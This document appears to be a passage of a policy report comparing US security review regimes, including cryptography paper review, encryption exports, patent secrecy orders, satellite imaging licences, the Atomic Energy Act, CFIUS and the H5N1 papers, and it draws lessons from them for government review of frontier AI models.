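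In 1981 they proposed a voluntary scheme instead. An author would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it "promptly", with no other deadline, and explain as far as it could any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could decline to take part or ignore the result. On the scale in the first section, the NSA had early access and the right to give advice.

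One member, George Davida, dissented. He was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, and he had personal reasons to be suspicious. In 1978 the Patent Office had responded to his application for an encryption device with a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. The letter imposing the order gave no reason or end date and didn't mention an appeal. The Patent Office lifted the order within months, after protests and a lot of press coverage. In his minority report, Davida argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real code systems. He also thought that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report when it asked for more control.

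By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found a security problem in two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so this was a reasonable test of the scheme's routine work, but a poor test of the NSA's main fear, that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough would slip past the reviewers. A voluntary scheme can work well for years and still miss such a paper, because its author may be the person least willing to wait. Congress never made the review of papers compulsory, so Davida's fear didn't come true either, and the larger fight moved to software.

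### Encryption exports

The Munitions List classed encryption software with tanks and missiles, which made less and less sense as ordinary companies began to need it. Banks, for example, used it to protect customers' passwords on their websites. The State Department issued the export licences and relied heavily on the NSA's technical advice. In the mid-1990s it generally let companies export mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers.

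The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, advised the government in its 1996 report to relax the export rules on encryption gradually but not abolish them. It also recommended that no law stop Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States. Most of the committee's members had received classified briefings, but the committee still concluded that the country could debate the policy in public, because the secret details weren't essential to the main arguments. The report cited a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review, which had warned that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and ultimately weaken the country's security.

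Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government for the right to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1992 he had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials had told him that Snuffle was a munition. In 1996 a federal judge in San Francisco held that source code is speech. She then ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that blocks speech before it happens.

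In November 1996, while the case was under way, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved most civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The Defence Department then had to work through ordinary licence review, where other departments could outvote it. But the order kept controls in place even where foreign suppliers sold comparable products, and stated that courts could not review questions about foreign supply without exposing secrets. It also stated that the government controlled software because of what it could do, rather than any information it contained, which was plainly a response to Bernstein.

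Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again. An appeals court upheld his victory by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected mainly to the procedure. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court, and cases that reached the President had no deadline. The ruling never became settled law, because the court withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges. The government rewrote its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

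The rules of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers in most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could post public source code online after notifying the government. In the older list of questions and answers from the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, exporters asked when the "30-day clock" started, and whether it would count against them if they heard nothing for 30 days and shipped the product.

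The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) loosened the rules further by dropping the 30-day wait for most mass-market encryption products. Companies could register online, export immediately and send in a report each year. Only a few categories still needed a review.

That is roughly the system today under License Exception ENC, which lets companies export encryption without an individual licence if they meet its conditions. They can export many products immediately, but for more sensitive ones they must submit a "classification request" and report sales twice a year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the more sensitive products include equipment for running large networks, source code that isn't public, and products customised for government customers.

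The wait is simple for one class of product described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC*. A company that files a complete request on 1 March can ship to Germany the same day, since Germany is on a list of favoured countries. It can ship to Brazil on 31 March even without a reply, unless officials have put the request on hold. The bureau's 2008 guidance excluded days on hold from the count. The company can't use the exception to ship to a few embargoed countries, such as Iran. Some other products still need a licence before they go to a government outside the favoured group.

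Exporters still send encryption filings to the NSA, through an official called the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, as well as to BIS. The NSA therefore sees the more sensitive products before most foreign customers do, but companies don't need its approval. If it objects, it has to persuade BIS to act within the 30 days, because otherwise the exporter may proceed. This resembles the 30-day access period in the June order, except that an encryption exporter knows the consequences of each possible answer.

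### Secret patents

The Patent Office acted against Davida under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. 181 and following). A patent applicant normally explains the invention to the public and in return gets the sole right to exploit it for some years. The Act lets the government stop this exchange after the inventor has supplied the explanation.

The Patent Office screens new applications and shows the sensitive ones to the Defence Department, the Energy Department and other agencies the President has named. If the head of any of these agencies believes that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office must order secrecy. It can't weigh the invention's commercial value against the danger. A single defence agency can therefore veto publication, which is the strongest power on the scale. While the order lasts, the inventor can't get a patent and needs permission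 to tell anyone about the invention.

In practice, the agencies have about six months to act, since an inventor who has heard nothing by then can apply for patents abroad. An order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can renew it for another year, any number of times, if it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though the letter Davida received didn't mention this right.

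Annual renewal appears to be mostly a formality. At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's figures. Over the previous five fiscal years, the office had imposed 674 new orders and lifted 81. It lifted none in fiscal 2021. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) had noted that agencies renewed most orders year after year.

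More than half of those 674 orders came in fiscal 2024, when the Patent Office imposed 356, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. The figures don't show why the number rose. The Navy asked for 168 of the 2024 orders, the Air Force for 113, and the NSA for two, its first in at least five years. Of the 356 orders, 145 concerned export-controlled technology, 94 concerned classified information, and 102 were of a more general type.

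The Federation of American Scientists (2016) pointed out that most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to pay for. An engineer at a missile company may not want to publish anyway. The harder cases are "John Doe" orders, which the Patent Office imposes on private inventors when the government has no property interest in their work. It issued 25 of these in fiscal 2023 and none in fiscal 2024, so the recent surge seems to have involved inventions with some government connection.

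John Doe secrecy orders restrict private speech in advance, much as the encryption rules did, but the Federation of American Scientists reported after fiscal 2007 that nobody had successfully challenged their constitutionality in court. Bernstein could show a judge his program and explain what he wanted to teach with it, whereas an inventor under a secrecy order can't explain the invention to a newspaper, and other inventors under such orders don't know they have an ally.

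The Act gives inventors a right to compensation, which the encryption rules never did. Once an examiner finds that the invention would otherwise have earned a patent, its owner can claim from the agency for the damage that secrecy caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If the owner and the agency can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair and the owner can sue for the rest. Losses are hard to prove, because an inventor who was never allowed to sell the invention can only forecast what it would have earned, unlike a company that has sales records from before a ban.

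The best evidence on the wider harms of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the government imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 patent applications and lifted nearly all the orders soon after it ended. The economist Daniel Gross compared areas of technology that the orders hit heavily with areas they hit less. He found that the affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, and that secrecy held back both commercial use and later inventions that might have built on the hidden ones. He also found signs that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. That is a real benefit in wartime, but it is less clear that it justifies orders that last for decades in peacetime, when the secret may have become common knowledge elsewhere.

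More recent evidence is scarce. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any invention released from secrecy in 2018 had since been patented, the Patent Office said it had no record of one. Perhaps the inventions had lost their value or their owners had lost interest. The government doesn't seem to track what happens to these inventions, so it can't know how much harm its secrecy does.

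### Photographs from space

Since 1992, American companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to run satellites that photograph the Earth. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licences on the department's behalf, but the Secretary of Defense decides what national security requires and the Secretary of State decides what foreign policy requires. The most important conditions in a civilian agency's licence may therefore come from the Pentagon.

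For years the main condition was a limit on resolution, the size of the smallest patch of ground a picture can show. A car is a small smudge at 50 centimetres, but at 25 centimetres an analyst has a better chance of telling it from a pickup truck. Until 2014 the largest American company, DigitalGlobe, could not sell pictures sharper than 50 centimetres to ordinary customers, even when its satellites could take them. The Commerce Department then lowered the limit to 25 centimetres after the company pointed to foreign competition.

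Licence reviews could also be slow. In 2017 they took 91 days on average, and two of the 16 applications took more than 120 days, according to SpaceNews. Officials said an agreement between the departments that year had sped up the process.

The Commerce Department tried to reform the system in 2019. Its first draft sorted satellites into "low risk" and "high risk", and companies complained that nearly all of them would end up as high risk, SpaceNews reported. In May 2020 the department replaced this with a test of what customers could already buy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) divides satellites into three tiers:

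- Tier 1 covers satellites whose data is "substantially the same" as data from sources without an American licence, such as foreign companies. They face only basic conditions.
- Tier 2 covers satellites that only other American licence holders can match. These must also obey orders to limit imaging.
- Tier 3 covers satellites that nobody can match. The Defence Department can add temporary conditions for these.

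A company whose satellite has unmatched capabilities might learn on 1 March that its application is complete. The Commerce Department must choose a tier by 8 March. The Defence Department then has 21 days to ask for extra conditions, and the company must receive an answer by 30 April. If it doesn't, it can demand the licence, and officials must issue it within three days unless they have "specific, credible evidence" that the company will break the rules.

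The Defence Department has a great deal of power over Tier 3. The Commerce Secretary is supposed to write the least restrictive condition and to consider six questions, including whether the risk is "specific and compelling" and whether a milder measure would work. But under the regulation, the Secretary has to treat the Defence Department's findings on those questions as final. If the Commerce Department disagrees, it can take the dispute through three committees and eventually to the President, but at each committee the draft licence must contain the conditions that the Defence or State Department wants. Other agencies can only keep appealing, whereas in an export licensing dispute they can outvote the Defence Department.

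The Secretary of Defense can also have a company stop taking or selling pictures of a particular area, a power often called shutter control. The Secretary must make this decision personally, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The restriction should cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary, and officials must consider alternatives such as delaying or blurring the pictures. The Commerce Department must pass the order on at once. If it disagrees, it can take its objection to the White House while the company complies.

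Companies have weaker rights. They can appeal against a refusal, a tier or a condition within 21 days, and can go to court if the Commerce Department rejects the appeal. But they can't appeal anything that involves "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions", and the government could stretch that phrase to cover most security conditions.

The 2020 rule left the Defence Department's power over each unmatched satellite largely intact but reduced the number of satellites it applied to. It also made extra conditions expire after a year, though officials can extend them twice, or for longer if the Secretary of Defense or State personally asks. According to ExecutiveGov, the restrictions on the most capable satellites lapsed on 19 July, three years after the tiers were introduced. The rule itself had already removed most limits on resolution, according to the Office of Space Commerce's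 *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. One exception is Israel, because a 1996 law bars American companies from publishing pictures of it that are sharper than those customers can buy elsewhere. New licences now take 14 days on average, Payload reports.

### The Iran blackout

The government has never formally used shutter control, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). It has achieved the same result in other ways. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

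In 2026, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, newspapers used satellite pictures from Planet Labs to report on damaged American bases and on a strike that killed 175 people at an Iranian school. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. A spokesperson said at that point that no government had ordered the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

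On 4 April, Planet stopped the supply indefinitely. It told customers that the government had asked all satellite companies to withhold pictures "voluntarily". The Pentagon wouldn't say whether it had made the request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Vantor, another large American company, also restricted its pictures but said it had received no explicit request. SatNews (2026) reported that Planet had reopened its archive by early July. It wrote of government "directives", but Planet's email described a request.

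The strongest argument for the blackout was that Iran could use fresh pictures to aim missiles at American troops. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepted that argument for a two-week delay, because troops and aircraft move. He thought it much weaker for an indefinite delay, and suspected that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. The blackout had large gaps. Reporters bought pictures from the European company Airbus and used free ones from European public satellites. *The Washington Post* checked pictures that Iran had released against older ones from Planet, and found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at American military sites.

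A formal order, unlike a request, would have required the Secretary to decide personally and to seek the smallest area and shortest period for the restriction. Planet could have refused the request, but the US government is one of its largest customers, as *It probably will start a precedent* notes. Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) argues that governments should write such restrictions into licences or give formal orders, rather than leave them to a company's judgement during a war. The GPT-5.6 preview two months later also followed an informal request outside the published procedure.

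### Why some controls loosened and others didn't

| | Cryptography papers, 1981 scheme | Encryption exports today | Patents | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agency's power | Advice | Early sight of sensitive products | Can require secrecy alone | Sets conditions and can halt imaging |
| Time limit | "Promptly" | 30 days | About six months, then yearly renewal | 21 days for conditions, 60 for a licence |
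| Appeal for the civilian | Committee of five | Ordinary licence procedures | Commerce Secretary, and a claim for compensation | Commerce Secretary and courts, but not on military matters |
| Outcome | 2 of about 46 papers raised problems | Most products leave at once | 6,471 orders in effect in 2024 | Most resolution limits gone, but an informal blackout in 2026 |

Foreign supply was the main reason the United States loosened its rules on satellite images. Once a customer could buy the same picture from Airbus, an American limit hurt American companies and hid very little. The 2020 rule requires officials to check, for each satellite, whether comparable images are available elsewhere.

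Foreign supply also mattered for encryption, though the government refused to say so in 1996. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign products containing encryption, made in 35 countries. Commercial pressure grew at the same time because online shops needed strong encryption and American software companies wanted to sell it worldwide.

Bernstein's case probably affected the form of the new rules more than their direction. The government rewrote its rules only months after he won on appeal, but it had already loosened them at the end of 1998, when it let companies export stronger 56-bit encryption after a review. When the government freed public source code, it removed the part of the controls that looked most like censorship, just before a larger panel of judges could rule on the question.

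None of these pressures applied to patents. The Act doesn't require officials to check whether a foreign company already sells something similar. Most of the affected inventors depend on government money, so they have little reason to sue or lobby, and privately funded inventors can't describe what they have lost. Agencies can also renew the orders with almost no effort. An expiry date that officials can extend every year is not enough to make a control shrink when it is no longer useful. The satellite rule works better because someone has to compare the product with the market, and because extensions become harder to get.

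### Where the likeness to AI models fails

An NSA reviewer could read an entire cryptography paper, and a patent examiner sees the whole invention. Engineers can work out a satellite's resolution from its camera and orbit before launch. Nobody can read a frontier model in this way, so its developer discovers what it can do by testing it, and users may find more after its release. A 30-day limit that suits a router with known encryption may therefore be too short for a model, and a longer limit would still not guarantee that the testers had found everything.

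This also makes the market test harder to copy. Officials can buy a French satellite photograph and compare its resolution with that of an American one, and both sides will agree on the measurement in centimetres. Two AI models may write software equally well even though only one can break into a power station. A foreign government may also keep its model for itself. Because the June order classifies the benchmark, an American developer trying to prove that a Chinese model is just as capable might not know which abilities to compare, a problem satellite companies don't have.

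The precedents also differ in how long the information stays sensitive. A picture of an airfield loses most of its military value in a couple of weeks, whereas the NSA expected its codes to last for decades. A model that finds software flaws falls in between, because its advantage shrinks as defenders repair the flaws and competitors catch up. Temporary conditions like those for Tier 3 satellites would therefore suit a hosted model, but not published weights.

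Bernstein's legal argument may not apply to model weights either. He won because programmers read source code to learn from each other. No human can read a model's weights for their meaning, so a court might see them as closer to a machine than to an essay. Developers could instead argue that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive a model's answers, a question that the Fable order raised and American courts haven't settled.

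The good outcome of freeing encryption is weak evidence that the NSA's warnings about AI will prove exaggerated, because encryption is mostly defensive. When the government freed it, the NSA lost some ability to listen in, but banks and their customers gained protection, and online commerce grew as strong encryption spread. Wallerstein had warned in 1982 that too much secrecy about codes could leave businesses open to sabotage. An AI model that finds security flaws can be used to attack a hospital's network as well as protect it, so a mistaken decision to release one could directly hurt the people whom freer encryption helped.

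Wallerstein doubted that the 1981 scheme would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other. Problem papers were rare, and the NSA understood the subject because it used codes every day. The scheme fits the cyber part of AI review well, since there are only a few frontier developers and the NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers. It fits much less well if officials want the same agency to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological virus. The developers also have far more at stake than the professors did. An academic who waited a month for the NSA's comments lost little, because the journal was still reviewing the paper.

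## Precedents where civilian bodies decided and the military advised

For the most capable satellites, the Commerce Department issues the licence but must accept the Defence Department's findings. The United States has also used the opposite arrangement, in which defence officials hear about plans early and may object, but someone else decides. Congress chose this arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, after a public dispute over how much power the Army should keep. Later governments used versions of it for foreign purchases of American companies and for research on dangerous viruses.

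### The May–Johnson bill

In the autumn of 1945, the Army still ran the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, and Congress had to decide who would take it over. The Interim Committee, which had advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, drafted what became the May–Johnson bill. On 3 October, President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, civilians who had led much of the country's wartime science. They argued that only a commission with sweeping powers could prevent misuse of atomic energy.

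The bill created a commission, so its critics had to find the Army's influence in the details. A full-time administrator and deputy would run daily operations. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, both were meant to be civilians, but the President could appoint military men if he declared a security threat. The museum regards such provisions as back doors to continued military influence.

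Some of the project's most famous physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, did not. The four main project sites agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society (APS). Truman dropped his support for the bill before the end of November.

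On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which at first left the military out of the commission's work. Groves objected that its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full time, because he thought more eminent people would accept a part-time post, according to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*. According to Time's *All Over Again*, senators agreed that the country should keep the bomb's secret, though scientists told them there was none, and were really arguing over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

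Groves then persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. The first version would have let the board take up anything it thought related to the common defence and security, which could have meant almost everything the commission did. After a public outcry, senators narrowed this to military applications. The Senate passed the amended bill by voice vote in June 1946, after little more than two hours. The House wanted a military member on the commission itself, but the senators refused and the House "backed down", as Time put it. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

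### What the Military Liaison Committee could do

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave decisions on atomic energy to five commissioners, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. They could hold no other job, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A Military Liaison Committee advised them. Its members came from the War and Navy Departments, whose Secretaries decided how many to send. Congress soon afterwards combined the two departments in what became the Defence Department.

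The commission had to "advise and consult" with the committee on all atomic matters that the committee "deems to relate to military applications". The officers therefore decided what counted as military, and the commissioners could not keep a subject from them by calling it civilian. The Act named some of these subjects:

- the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs
- the allocation of fissionable material (such as plutonium or enriched uranium) for military research
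- the control of information about making or using atomic weapons

The commission had to keep the committee "fully informed" of all such matters before it, and the committee had to keep the commission fully informed of the two departments' atomic work. The committee could also send written recommendations at any time.

If the committee concluded that something the commission had done, planned to do or failed to do was adverse to the departments' responsibilities, it could appeal by referring the matter to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. If either Secretary agreed, he could take it to the President, whose decision was final.

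Suppose the commission planned in 1947 to publish a paper on purifying plutonium, and the committee's officers thought it would help a foreign bomb programme. The commission had to tell them about the plan. If they objected and the Secretary of the Navy agreed, he could appeal to Truman even if the Secretary of War thought the paper harmless. But the clause set no deadline for the appeal and did not require the commission to wait for the answer. On the first section's scale, the committee had full powers of access and advice but only part of the fourth power, because an objection alone could not stop the commission.

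The armed forces could also influence the work through the commission's Division of Military Application, which a serving or retired officer had to direct. At least once a year, the President decided how much fissionable material should be produced and whether the commission could make weapons. He could also order it to hand over bombs to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act does not "say anything about the use of nuclear weapons", although people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's authority to launch them.

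Truman settled two large disputes between the civilians and the military, and each side won one. In 1948 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal wanted the armed forces to take custody of the finished bombs, but Truman left the bombs with the commission. In 1949 the commission split three to two against an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. A Secretary of Defense could probably have taken questions this large to the President without a statute. The liaison clause helped the officers below him more, because it required the commission to show them its plans while they could still object.

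The arrangement lasted. When Congress rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, it kept the Military Liaison Committee.

### Secrecy under civilian control

The scientists who fought the May–Johnson bill had wanted civilian control and more freedom to publish. The 1946 Act established civilian control and endorsed the "free interchange of ideas", but it also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Anything in the category was secret until the commission decided that it could be published safely. If a chemist in a private laboratory had worked out a better way to enrich uranium, with no government money, the discovery would have been restricted data from the start.

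Congress put civilians in charge of atomic secrets but still required them to keep a great many. Anyone who passed on restricted data with reason to believe it would be used to help a foreign nation could go to prison for ten years. If the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and required inventors to report their work within 60 days. The NSA never obtained comparable restrictions on academic papers on cryptography.

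The commission also differed from a panel that reviews private products, because Congress made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it, which left very little private activity to approve. Even a licence for a peaceful use of atomic energy required a report to Congress and then a 90-day wait while Congress was in session. The commission could then refuse anyone whose licence it thought "inimical to the common defense and security". It made this judgement itself, and the officers could contest it only by treating the licence as a military matter.

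This monopoly makes the Act a weaker precedent for AI than the phrase "civilian control" suggests. The commissioners could overrule the Army on technical questions because they had inherited the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and records. A civilian AI panel would judge models built by private companies, and might have to borrow much of its expertise from those companies or from the NSA. The commission's ownership also created a conflict of interest, since the same body promoted atomic energy and policed its dangers. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

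### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

While Congress argued over domestic control, the State Department worked on international control. A committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a panel of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the panel, and Oppenheimer provided much of its expertise in physics. Groves sat on Acheson's committee, so the Army was represented here too. The State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946, while senators were still rewriting McMahon's bill.

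The consultants did not think inspectors alone could enforce a treaty banning atomic weapons. A country that ran its own uranium plants for peaceful power could divert some of the output to bombs, and an inspector would have to prove what the plant's managers intended. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. National governments would keep only safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials.

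This made cheating easier to recognise. If no government was allowed to own an enrichment plant, inspectors who found one had found a violation, whatever its owner claimed to use it for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize the plants on theirs, and no country would quickly gain a decisive lead.

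Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority and added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the Baruch Plan, which he presented on 14 June 1946, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

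The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban the weapons at once and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months, with methods of control to follow. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its monopoly while inspectors mapped Soviet industry. Under the Soviet plan, American bombs would have been destroyed before anyone could check Soviet laboratories. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet agreement. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

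The United States had therefore pursued domestic control and arms control of the same technology in the same year, through different bodies. The domestic commission needed the support of only Congress and the President. It would succeed if the plants ran, the secrets were kept and the bombs were ready when the President wanted them. Baruch needed Moscow's consent, which the commission could not secure however well it did its work at home. Only his plan was arms control under the five tests for distinguishing security review, export control and arms control, because it required both rivals to accept the same limit.

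Lilienthal's panel had proposed giving dangerous atomic plants to an international authority. He later became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American plants.

The 1946 Act also provided that any later treaty or agreement that Congress approved would override conflicting parts of the Act, and it required the commission to give such an agreement "maximum effect". If the Baruch Plan had led to such an agreement, it would have taken precedence without Congress having to amend the Act. The Act banned exchanging information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. Because the plan failed, Congress never made the declaration, and the ban remained until Congress loosened it in the 1950s.

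### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals in which foreigners buy or invest in American businesses. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975. The Treasury chairs it, and the Defence Department is one of nine permanent members. According to CFIUS's report on 2025, the others are the Departments of State, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative, and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat from each buyer but isn't a full member.

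Most companies file voluntarily, though they must file for some deals involving critical technologies or foreign governments. The committee can also open a case itself, which gives companies a reason to file. If it clears a deal, it generally can't reopen the case later unless someone lied or broke a condition.

For each case, the Treasury usually names another department to share the lead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives the example of an American company that supplies critical parts for a weapon system. The Defence Department would help lead the review, recommend conditions if it found a danger, and check that the company obeyed them.

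Suppose a Dutch company files a notice on 1 March to buy an Ohio firm that makes valves for American submarines. The committee has 45 days, until mid-April, to review the deal. Under *Executive Order 13456* (Federal Register, 2008), any member can force an investigation by advising the chair that the deal poses an unresolved threat to national security. The Defence Department does so, and the committee gets another 45 days, until the end of May. In extraordinary circumstances, the head of a lead agency may ask the Treasury for 15 more days.

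The Defence Department might want the valves to keep being made in Ohio, with a government-approved security officer. The 2008 order requires it to give the committee a written statement of the threat, the weaknesses the deal would expose and the possible consequences, along with the conditions it thinks reasonably necessary. The committee must approve those conditions before anyone negotiates them with the companies. Defence officials may make their own inquiries, but they may speak to the companies only through the lead agency or in its presence, so that the companies don't receive nine separate sets of demands.

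If the members can't agree on whether to recommend blocking the sale, they send the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The Defence Department has the full fourth power on the first section's scale. It can prolong a case alone and send a dispute to the President, but it can't block the sale. An earlier order gave disputes an even shorter route to the President, requiring the chair to send him the differing views whenever the committee wasn't unanimous after an investigation, according to the National Archives' *Executive Orders*.

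Cases rarely reach that stage. In 2025 companies filed 207 full notices and 140 declarations, which are shorter filings that the committee answers within 30 days.

| Full notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 207 |
| Went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Cleared with an agreement on conditions | 15 |
| Withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned | 10 |
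| Blocked by the President | 2 |

From 2016 to 2025, presidents issued decisions on nine of 2,263 notices. Most of the committee's influence comes earlier, when companies accept conditions or give up. In seven of the ten abandoned cases, either officials had found no conditions that would remove the danger or the companies had refused the ones offered.

The 51 refiled notices also show that the time limits are less strict than they look. When time runs out, the companies can withdraw their notice with the committee's permission and refile it, which restarts the review. In most of the 2025 withdrawals, officials had already told the companies that the deal posed a security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the proposed conditions. Refusing to refile would have risked a presidential ban, so refiling was not entirely voluntary.

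The outcome can also depend on who is President. In December 2024 the committee failed to agree on whether Japan's Nippon Steel should be allowed to buy U.S. Steel, and President Biden blocked the sale in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review of the same purchase, and the deal closed in June with a security agreement.

Advising on this scale takes a lot of staff. GAO's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018) found that the Defence Department helped lead 99 cases in 2017, 57% more than in 2012, while the responsible office grew from 12 authorised positions to 17. By March 2022 it had 60 positions, 52 of them held by contractors. Its yearly funding for the work rose from an average of $2.4 million to $24.5 million. Some of the staff monitor past deals. The number of active agreements setting conditions on deals grew from about five in 2000 to nearly 230 by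 the end of 2022, and the Defence Department and the Treasury managed most of them, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

The committee judges who will own a company and does not assess whether the company's product is safe to sell. An American could buy the valve maker without any review. The committee's conditions also only work if there is a company to inspect for years afterwards. They could work for a hosted AI model, whose developer might accept an outside monitor or keep certain staff away from the weights.

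### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, paid for both studies. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

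The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for its opinion. The board consisted mostly of outside scientists and other experts. Federal agencies, including the Defence Department, had representatives who could speak but not vote. The board's recommendations went to the NIH director and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and were not binding on either official or on the journals.

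In December 2011 the board recommended publishing both papers without the details that would let others build the viruses. Selected scientists would receive the full version, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The NIH agreed, and both journals held the papers back even though the advice was "nonbinding", as CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported.

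The World Health Organization then held a meeting of experts in February 2012, where the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They revised their papers, and the board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the authors, heard from flu experts and public health officials, and received a classified security briefing. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

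NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the papers no longer gave a would-be attacker anything immediately useful, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Knowing the mutations might help health officials to spot threatening strains in birds and choose vaccines. The majority also worried that foreign governments would stop sharing information on flu if the United States kept such findings to itself.

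The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently. They thought his altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the original and that the paper could help someone misuse the work in the near term. They also doubted the benefits. Natural viruses might evolve along other paths, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract the people watching for real outbreaks. The dissenters also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

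The Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the board's recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board delayed two papers for months without any legal power to do so. This worked because there were only two research teams and two journals, all easy to find, and because the NIH paid for the research. A scientist with private money and a website could have ignored the board. The researchers could also answer its objections with better evidence, and the members could change their minds without undoing a formal ban.

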